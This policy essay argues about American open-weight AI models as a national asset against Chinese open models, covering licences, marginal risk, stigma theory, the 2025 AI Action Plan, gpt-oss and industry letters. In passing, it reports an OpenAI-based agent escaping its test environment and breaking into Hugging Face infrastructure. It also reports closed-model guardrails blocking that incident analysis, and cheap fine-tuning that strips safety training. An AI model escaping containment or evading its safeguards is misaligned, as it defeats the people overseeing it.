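# Open-weight AI models as an American national asset against Chinese open models

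## What open-weight models are and what a stigma on them would look like

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are published. Anyone can download them and run or modify the model. American, Chinese and European developers all publish such models. Until 2025 much of the American debate about them concerned safety, because criminals can download the weights too. In 2025 the White House, OpenAI and a campaign of researchers began to describe American open-weight models as a strategic good. The White House did so in its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. By then several of the strongest open-weight models came from China.

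That turn has several possible explanations. Americans may have dropped a stigma on openness, they may have had a stigma that was really about China, or they may never have had one and simply revised their estimate of the risk. Telling these apart requires defining open-weight models and stigma.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each new token by running the earlier ones through its weights. Amazon's Ergo, a model for software development and business tasks released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing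 a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying that cost again.

Ergo is an open-weight model. When Amazon (2026) introduced it, the company compared it with Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model that customers can use only through its developer, Anthropic, or a licensed host. A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so outsiders can retrace how the developer made it. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Olmo 3, released by the American nonprofit Ai2 in November 2025, as the most recent fully open model for research.

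Many releases fall between these types. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, as Lambert notes. People often use "open source" loosely for the whole range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

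Licences differ too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Meta and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to certain of their models and have more than $20 million in revenue. Ergo's licence is free, but users must follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Courts have tested few of these terms, and a person who means harm can ignore them.

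### What a downloader can do

A customer of a closed service sends text to the company's computers and gets text back. The company can log the exchange, refuse the request, alter the model or retire it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private hardware, so medical or financial records don't have to be sent to an outside company. They can also compress the model, inspect its internal workings, train it further, and keep the same version for years, which matters to scientists who need to repeat an experiment.

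American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes a recent case in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work. It then completed the analysis with an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, which let it keep the sensitive data in house.

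Few people own machines that can hold a model with a trillion weights, so many users rent open-weight models from a cloud host. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo's standard service. A host knows which models its customers run and could watch for some kinds of misuse, but by default the developer sees none of this activity if it is a different company.

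A developer also cannot take a release back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of five distinctive properties of open weights, along with broader access, easier customisation, local use and weak monitoring. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media (*Open vs. closed*, 2026) that the public risk comes more from outsiders possessing a model than from their seeing it.

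### Fine-tuning, distillation and marginal risk

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. It can teach the model legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing. Another team needed only about a hundred examples to remove a model's safety training.

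Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used one such service to strip a model's protections. The developer of a closed model can shut the service down afterwards, an option that developers of open models lack. They can instead filter dangerous material out of the data before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this filtering was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

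Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires a large number of the other model's answers but not its weights, so a rival can distil a closed model through the developer's ordinary paid service. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI of distilling American companies' models. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that the charge was technically plausible. The accusation concerns how Moonshot trained its model, and would be the same if Moonshot had never released the weights.

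Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing a release in steps: name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, then ask what risk the open model adds, how hard that risk is to defend against, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

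In one of their two worked examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. In the other, fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable because open image models had made these easy for amateurs to create and there were already real victims.

An American open-weight release adds less if a Chinese developer has already published a model of equal ability. An official could therefore oppose American open weights one year and support them the next without changing principles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects to this reasoning on the grounds that even if each release adds only a little to the one before, a long series of releases can add a lot.

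### Stigma and disputed norms

The sociologist Erving Goffman used "stigma" for an attribute that deeply discredits the person who has it. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the idea to states, using a four-part description from the sociologists Link and Phelan: people label a difference, attach a stereotype to the label, separate "us" from "them", and then lower the labelled party's standing and discriminate against it. A public ranking of countries by corruption labels them, and may even affect how much aid they get, but Adler-Nissen calls it full stigma only when there is also loss of status and discrimination.

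A stigma can attach to what someone does or to what someone is, including their nationality. Goffman held that the second kind is harder to shed, a claim Adler-Nissen treats with some caution. She adds that behaviour can come to be seen as identity, so that a party stays discredited after it has changed how it behaves. The group that tries to impose the stigma, which she calls the "audience of normals", does not always succeed. The target may accept the judgment and reform, as West Germany did after 1945. It may deny that it differs from anyone else (Austria is her example), or it may treat the stigma as a source of pride, as Cuba did. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping argued that China's open-weight approach is fairer than closed American models. If a stigma exists, his argument would fit the Cuban pattern, though it would also fit ordinary salesmanship.

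Her theory is about states, so applying it to companies and their products takes some care. Americans also label dangerous products and treat them differently when they restrict them, but that isn't a stigma. Such treatment of a model becomes a stigma when it doesn't respond to evidence about that particular model. In November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government restrict new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive applications unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place. A restriction with that exception is more consistent with an estimate of risk than an unconditional ban.

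*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2018) adds a second distinction, between disputes over whether a norm is valid and disputes over where it applies. *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) illustrates this with generic drugs. A campaigner who says that patents should not govern medicines disputes the norm's validity. Most campaigners disputed only its application, asking for wider exceptions in health emergencies. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares six norms, including the bans on torture and commercial whaling, and finds that norms tend to weaken under disputes over validity and to survive disputes over application.

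Suppose the norm is that developers should keep the weights of highly capable models to themselves. Someone who argues that open release is good no matter who does it disputes the norm's validity, and if that view spreads, Chinese releases should benefit too. Someone who says American companies should release weights because Chinese companies do is instead disputing whom the norm applies to, so the norm could survive and still count against Chinese developers. The norm is only a few years old and no treaty backs it, so the findings on torture and whaling are a loose guide.

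### Five cases and four explanations

Comparing open and closed models from America and China can separate the possible explanations. Open models from allied countries are a useful fifth case because they are foreign but not Chinese. Alibaba's new flagship is now a prominent example of a closed Chinese model. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company kept the model's weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships in the series. The table shows which models Americans would be expected to disapprove of under each explanation.

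| Case | Example | Stigma on the act of release | Stigma on the actor | Stigma only on the two combined | No stigma, only a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American open | Ergo | Yes | No | No | Depends on the model's abilities and on what others have already published |
| American closed | Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No | No | Depends on its abilities and the developer's safeguards |
| Chinese open | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same as for an American open model with the same test results |
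| Chinese closed | Qwen4-Max | No | Yes | No | As for an American closed model, plus the risk of sending data to a Chinese company |
| Allied open | Mistral Large 4 (France) | Yes | No | No | Same as for an American open model with the same test results |

A formula makes the logic exact. Let O be 1 for an open model and 0 for a closed one, and let C be 1 for a Chinese developer and 0 for an American one. Then

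disapproval = a·O + n·C + j·(O × C) + R

where R is the estimated risk of the particular model. A stigma on the act means that a is above zero, and a stigma on the actor means that n is. If only the combination carries a stigma, then j alone is above zero. With no stigma all three are zero and R does all the work. For models of equal risk, j equals the gap between Chinese open and Chinese closed models minus the gap between American open and American closed ones. Chinese open models alone therefore cannot settle the matter, since a, n and j all raise their score.

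The weak point is R, which also varies with openness and nationality. Open weights make misuse harder to stop, regardless of who publishes them. A Chinese closed service receives its users' data, while a Chinese open model running on an American company's own machines need not send anything to China. Someone worried about data should therefore prefer the Chinese open model, while someone worried about misuse may well prefer the closed one. Americans may also have said little about Chinese closed models because few Americans use them, and in the table that silence would look like tolerance.

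Changes over time help with this. If Americans attached a stigma to publishing weights and dropped it in 2025, their view of both Chinese and American open models should have softened. A stigma on Chinese developers themselves should outlast a change of conduct, so Alibaba would gain little by closing its weights. A stigma only on the combination should ease once a Chinese developer stops publishing weights. Alibaba is not a clean test, because it also promised to make smaller models in the series available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. A risk estimate should change with new facts, and it should be able to rise again if, for instance, open models became able to help with serious attacks.

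### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights.
- 2024: The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency that wrote the report, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It advised the government to build the capacity to monitor open models and to act if their abilities grew.
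- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
- July and August 2025: The White House published the AI Action Plan, and OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. The White House reportedly considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and more than 20 companies signed a letter against restrictions on open models. By September, Mozilla wrote, Washington had debated a ban and declined it.
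- November and December 2026: Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights on 16 November, and Amazon released Ergo with open ones on 1 December.

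## How open weights became a stated American interest in 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company reported performance on par with OpenAI's o1, a closed model. It published the weights under the MIT licence and invited everyone to "distill & commercialize freely". It also published six smaller models distilled from R1, and reported that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

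A week later the stock market reacted, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in value in one day, GZERO Media reported. That evening, President Trump called the cheap Chinese model both a "positive" and a wake-up call for American industry.

Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told the House science committee in April that it was misleading to call R1 a "Sputnik moment", as some commentators had. He testified that DeepSeek's best advances were comparable to American models from mid-2024, which put the company about eight months behind. The significant development, in his view, was that China was now distributing models close to the frontier around the world, quickly and for free.

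### OpenAI's change of position

On 31 January, eleven days after the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit. When a user asked about opening up the company's work, Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) describes the question as about publishing research, while the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded it as about releasing model weights, so it may have covered both. Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that the matter wasn't the company's highest priority. On DeepSeek, he said OpenAI would produce better models but have a smaller lead than in previous years.

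The remark became famous without those qualifications. Altman was talking about strategy. He didn't say that open weights had turned out to be safer than OpenAI had thought, though his moral tone suggests someone giving up a prejudice. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to change its strategy. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI found a wholly closed approach harder to justify as competitors caught up.

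On 13 March, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's proposals for the coming AI Action Plan to the White House. He compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. He wrote that DeepSeek's models were risky to use in critical infrastructure because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them, and that Chinese law required it to comply with demands for user data. Lehane described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", so he counted the free release as part of the problem.

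Of the two dangers, the one to user data comes from DeepSeek's app and online service, not from copies of R1 running on other companies' machines. Manipulation could also affect downloaded weights, if the developer planted a flaw before release. Lehane didn't distinguish the service from the weights, and Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that it was unclear which OpenAI meant.

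The ban in that headline was narrower than it sounds. Lehane proposed keeping a Biden-era export rule's three tiers of countries, and suggested security requirements for data centres in the friendliest tier. One possible requirement was a ban on Chinese-made equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". The wording leaves unclear whether the ban would cover only the Chinese models that do these things, or all Chinese models on the assumption that they all do.

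In the same submission Lehane called open versus closed AI "a false choice". He wanted open models to be readily available to developers in friendly countries because this would strengthen the American advantage. He wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should protect American intellectual property while helping American models win out over Chinese ones. By March 2025 OpenAI favoured open weights as a way to spread American AI and warned against the best-known Chinese example. Such a warning is what a stigma on Chinese developers would look like, but it also came from a company asking its government to act against a competitor.

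### The open-model passage of the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains a short passage on open models under innovation, the first of the plan's three pillars. The White House begins with the familiar practical reasons to value open models: flexibility for startups, control over sensitive data, and rigorous academic research.

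None of these reasons depends on who made the model, so an American startup gets the same flexibility from a French or Chinese release. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that some of the uses the White House had in mind already ran mostly on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Startups were using it, while larger companies were more hesitant to adopt Chinese models.

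The White House then makes a national argument for open models: "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." The passage doesn't define those values, but the preceding part of the plan gives some idea of them. In it, the White House asks for AI built with free speech in mind and wants the government to buy only from developers whose language models are free from "top-down ideological bias". It also tells CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points. However, values built into an open model may not last, since anyone who downloads it can train them out.

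The White House says open models have "geostrategic value" because they "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research worldwide". The claim is hedged with "could" and "some areas", and the White House doesn't say what a country gains when the world adopts its models as a standard. The gain could be influence, sales of American chips and cloud services, or simply keeping Chinese models out of that role.

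The White House then leaves the choice to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer" and says that the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". This is a statement against compulsion in either direction. It recommends five actions:

- Improve the financial market for computing power. Large users often have to sign long contracts with the biggest cloud companies, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. The White House wants spot and forward markets like those for commodities, so that buyers could get computing power at short notice or fix a price in advance.
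- Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF).
- Build a lean, lasting organisation to run the NAIRR and connect more researchers and educators to it.
- Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research spending.
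- Have the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

Only the NTIA action mentions open models by name. The other four would also help a startup that trained a closed model. As worded, the NTIA action isn't limited to American models, so a small business that adopted Qwen would count towards the goal. The NTIA, which was now to promote open models, had earlier weighed their risks. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out that the agency ran the public consultation on open weights under President Biden.

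There was little money or legal force behind any of this. The plan's passage on open models includes no funding figure. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* says the plan isn't an executive order, although Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 required the administration to write the plan within 180 days. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025), described the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". Agencies could hold meetings and publish strategies under their existing powers, but a permanent NAIRR would need continued funding.

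The government could also have supported open models as a customer. In March, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, had asked the administration to prioritize open models for government use. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the White House didn't adopt the idea.

Even so, Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the endorsement unexpected, because some administration officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Chinese researchers had reportedly built military applications on Meta's Llama. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further than the White House. Its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described open models as "national security imperatives", a much stronger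 phrase than any in the plan's passage on open models.

### gpt-oss as a release and a political statement

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, thirteen days after the plan. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI stored most of the weights at low precision, about four bits each, so that the larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16. Both handle only text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model performed close to the company's closed model o4-mini, and the smaller one close to o3-mini.

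OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell them freely, and added a usage policy. It did not release the training data, so the models are open-weight but not fully open. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

OpenAI also kept the methods behind its strongest models secret. According to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components. Patel thought this was deliberate, because it let OpenAI publish a useful model without revealing anything that set its best products apart. The company also declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen and told reporters that others could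 run those tests, even though many people saw the release as America's answer to those models.

Altman said of the release that he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reported that OpenAI was also pitching the models to countries that wanted local control of their data and less dependence on cloud providers.

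OpenAI's policy post *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) makes the argument at length. The company planned to offer gpt-oss to foreign governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme and so support "the global buildout of AI on US-led rails". Lehane's submission had used the same metaphor, calling the rails "American" in some places and "democratic" in others. OpenAI expected open weights to encourage "swing states", countries that might go either way, to build on democratic rather than autocratic AI. It described AI models as a form of soft power and argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow. The White House's remark about geostrategic value had left out this link between adoption and influence over standards.

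OpenAI wrote that its models were designed to align with American policy priorities, and praised the Action Plan's treatment of open weights. It also called its support for open models "a consistent theme" in its work, quoting the March submission and listing earlier releases such as GPT-2 and the speech-recognition model Whisper. That claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark in January, or with the six years the company went without releasing an open-weight language model.

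In the March submission, Lehane had also proposed that China and the countries aligned with it be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems", but five months later OpenAI published weights that anyone, including people in China, could download and build on. A company can favor keeping its best models from China while releasing lesser ones to everyone, but OpenAI didn't explain in either document where the line should be drawn.

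### The ATOM Project

Lambert had started his own campaign a month earlier, announcing the American DeepSeek Project on 4 July 2025. According to Price (2025), in *Nathan Lambert’s ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*, its goal was to build, within two years, a fully open American model that matched the scale and performance of the publicly available frontier models of the time. Lambert worried that the next big research breakthrough would come out of Chinese models, chips or companies. In Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, he wrote that countless Chinese people were among the best he had worked with, but he feared that AI models would become less accountable and trustworthy because of "inevitable ties to the Chinese Government".

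On 4 August, the day before gpt-oss came out, Lambert relaunched the campaign as the ATOM Project, for American Truly Open Models. The launch text, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, is mainly an argument about research. American laboratories had led the field by sharing their work, as Google did with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Since then, the leading American companies had become more closed, while Chinese companies had begun sharing more of their work. Researchers use the models that are available to them. Lambert's example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Americans were largely doing this research, then the most exciting in the field, on Qwen.

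Lambert's evidence that America had fallen behind came from two public rankings and from download figures. In July 2024, Llama 3 was ahead of every open Chinese model. By August 2025, Chinese organisations had made the top ten open models on LMArena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and the top three on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Lambert counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one, and compared Meta to a solo athlete racing against a team.

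The ATOM Project updated that count in November 2025, listing about twenty laboratories in each country that released high-quality models. Many of the American ones released smaller models under more restrictive licences, and so had much less impact. By this account, America had plenty of laboratories but lacked large models with permissive licences. The list included OpenAI as a new entrant and moved Meta to a group whose plans were unclear.

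The campaign's request also grew. At first Lambert asked that America maintain "at least one lab" devoted to open models and equipped with more than 10,000 leading chips, although in the same text he called for several clusters of that size. On its later website, the campaign asks for "multiple labs". Lambert wanted results within six to twelve months. He argued against spreading the chips across many small projects, because none would have enough to train a leading model.

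Lambert estimated that the work would need at least 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100 and a team of fifty to a few hundred people. Renting 10,000 such chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. A single training run needs much less. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, or about nine days on 10,000 chips. But a laboratory also has to pay for failed attempts, experiments and smaller models, which is why Lambert called the widely quoted figure of $5 million for training DeepSeek's V3 misleading.

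The signatories included Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face; the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning; and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. *Can America Catch Up?*, from It's FOSS, also lists Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as a supporter. Many backers had something to gain. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Nvidia, where another signatory directed applied research, sells AI chips. Ai2, which employed Lambert and whose chief executive signed, was an obvious candidate for funding. Lambert described ATOM as a community movement and said he wasn't raising money.

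On 14 August, ten days after the ATOM Project's launch, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia to build fully open models for science, in a project led by Noah Smith of the University of Washington. A joint award of this size takes more than a few weeks to arrange, so neither the Action Plan nor the ATOM Project is likely to have caused it. It is still the clearest case from that summer of the government paying for open models rather than just encouraging them. At the assumed rent, though, the full $152 million would pay for 10,000 chips for less than a year, and the NSF's share would pay for about five months.

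### What the 2025 documents say about risk

The White House discusses misuse in the plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security, but not in the passage on open models. It warns that the most powerful systems may help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI is to test frontier models for such risks together with their developers, and to look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. Neither task depends on whether a model's weights are open. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in an American model whose developer wanted to publish the weights, the plan therefore has no rule for whether the developer's freedom to choose or the government's interest in security would come first.

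OpenAI's policy post contains nothing about misuse. In the model card, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges near the beginning that attackers could fine-tune away the refusals and that it could not take the release back. To test this risk, the company trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as it could make them, which it did not release, and judged that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the harmful version. OpenAI was assessing marginal risk, and it made the comparison without regard to which country the existing models came from.

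The security worries Lambert lists in the ATOM text are all about Chinese models: back doors, insecure code, censored answers, and cheap releases that undercut American competitors as subsidised exports have. He mentions the risk of releasing weights only in passing, when he credits the White House's Action Plan with a vision in which the benefits "far outweigh the current measured risks". The plan's own passage on open models does not weigh benefits against risks. Lambert also called the plan "an inflection point in the perception of open models", which suggests he thought attitudes had changed as well as the facts.

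Among these documents, only the model card explains what had become less dangerous or what Chinese releases had already made available. The others argue from competition, research and influence, and their arguments would be much the same whether or not the risk had fallen. If Americans had simply revised their estimate of the risk, one might expect more of the documents to explain why. But people promoting a policy seldom dwell on its dangers, and officials who accepted the NTIA's 2024 finding against restrictions had little reason to argue the point again a year later.

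## The case for American open weights as a national asset

In 2025 the White House and OpenAI asserted that widely used open models would benefit the country that made them. Investors, technology companies and policy writers worked out the reasoning over the following year. The fullest version comes from Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, which they wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. Combined with what others have argued, it goes roughly like this:

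1. Developers around the world will build on open models, because these are cheap and easy to adapt.
2. The country that supplies the models gains influence over technical standards, software tools, demand for chips, research, and the values in AI products.
3. Closed models can't fill this role, however capable they are.
4. China now supplies most of the strongest open models.
5. The United States should therefore promote its own open models and avoid rules that discourage them.

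Ramaswamy and Perault care more about the models people build on, which they call the "default layer", than about the ones people only use. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can easily switch to another, but a startup that builds a product on a model also writes software around it and tunes it on its own data, so its first choice tends to last. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that whoever supplies the default layer shapes the industry's incentives and norms. On this view, America could lose influence even if it kept the world's best closed models.

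The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), described a similar process in China's favour, in which wide adoption leads to improvements that lead to more adoption. It added that some Chinese advances in model design and training had already become industry standards.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, while Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open models, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and a16z were among the first to sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says Microsoft organised the letter and reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open weights. By 3 August, Microsoft (2026) counted more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not sign.

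The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. Their practical reasons for open models are much the same as those the White House gave, and they add that competition would spread the gains from AI beyond a few companies. They ask the government to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

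They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Their best-known example comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company turned to a Chinese open model during an incident in July 2026 after American closed models refused to help. Defenders in that position need a capable open model, but not necessarily an American one.

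The comparison with software is weaker on security than on cost. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "challenging if not impossible" to verify that open weights contain no hidden malicious instructions. The remark is about Chinese models, but American ones are equally hard to verify. Outsiders can test open weights more thoroughly than a closed service, whichever of the two countries the weights come from. It is therefore awkward to argue that openness will expose the flaws in American models while those in Chinese models may stay hidden.

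Despite its title, the letter does not mention China. The signatories ask the government not to restrict open models prematurely, and they do not limit the request to American models. Two of the first 25 signatories, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, are European, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed later. Most of their reasons would also apply to Chinese models. In the terms of the research on norms, they mostly dispute whether developers should keep weights closed at all, and then present the conclusion as good for America.

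That wording suits their businesses. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, whoever makes the model. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI among the companies that can host Chinese open models for paying customers, and all four signed. The delivery company DoorDash also signed, and it is one of three American users of Chinese open models that two House committees examined in a November 2026 report. A ban on Chinese models would cost some of these companies money even if American open models flourished.

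a16z described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025). Ramaswamy and Perault want federal agencies to consider open models on equal terms when they buy AI, and want the law to hold the people who misuse a model responsible instead of its developer. Both measures would make a16z's investments in these developers more valuable. The argument may still be right, but a16z would have a financial reason to make it even if it were wrong.

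### Zuckerberg's essay

Days after DeepSeek released R1, Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expected one global open-source standard to emerge and thought it should be American "for our own national advantage." On 10 August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models that run on a laptop.

The essay is as much about the distribution of power as about China. Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted American ones to become the best in the world. He thought American policy was hindering this, and complained in particular that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones.

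He also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reported. If that principle permits Meta to learn from a competitor's answers, it also permits Moonshot AI to do what the Trump administration accuses it of. The letter's signatories were more careful, calling distillation a legitimate technique but saying that the law should deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

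Meta can afford to give models away more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic because it earns its money elsewhere. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, noted that the word "advertising" doesn't appear in the essay, although Meta pays for its computing with advertising revenue, which came to $59.36 billion in one quarter. Meta's recent models had also fallen short of its rivals', and free models put pressure on rivals that sell access to theirs. Zuckerberg had been more open about such motives in 2024. *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) quotes him complaining that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build, an experience he didn't want to repeat with AI.

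Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Inquirer that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI. But Lane thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models, even if they were fully open.

Meta later released the weights of a larger model as Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* noted that three Chinese open models still scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents.

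### Why closed models may not be enough

The first premise has some support from governments' own projects. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were built, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both. So 23 of the 40 used open weights, but 21 did at least some training from scratch, which means countries with enough money and skill have an alternative to both American and Chinese models.

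Price is the main reason to doubt that closed models could take over the role. The developer of a closed model sets its price and has to recover the cost of training. Any company with servers can sell access to an open model without having paid for its training, so competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the House committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Closed developers could cut their prices, and some already let customers fine-tune their models, but they cannot match an open model's permanence or privacy without handing over the weights.

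*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a free product. This is a reason for public support even without Chinese competition. If hosts and users get most of the benefit, private companies will probably release fewer open models than would be useful.

### How much influence a supplier keeps

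A supplier keeps very little control over a model released under a permissive licence. Ramaswamy and Perault themselves point out that a developer cannot revoke an open licence and has limited power over what others do with the model, and they conclude that the law shouldn't hold the developer liable for misuse. But the same lack of control means that the developer cannot stop a foreign government from using the model. The United States can refuse to sell a country more chips, but it could not take back a model that the country's engineers had already downloaded.

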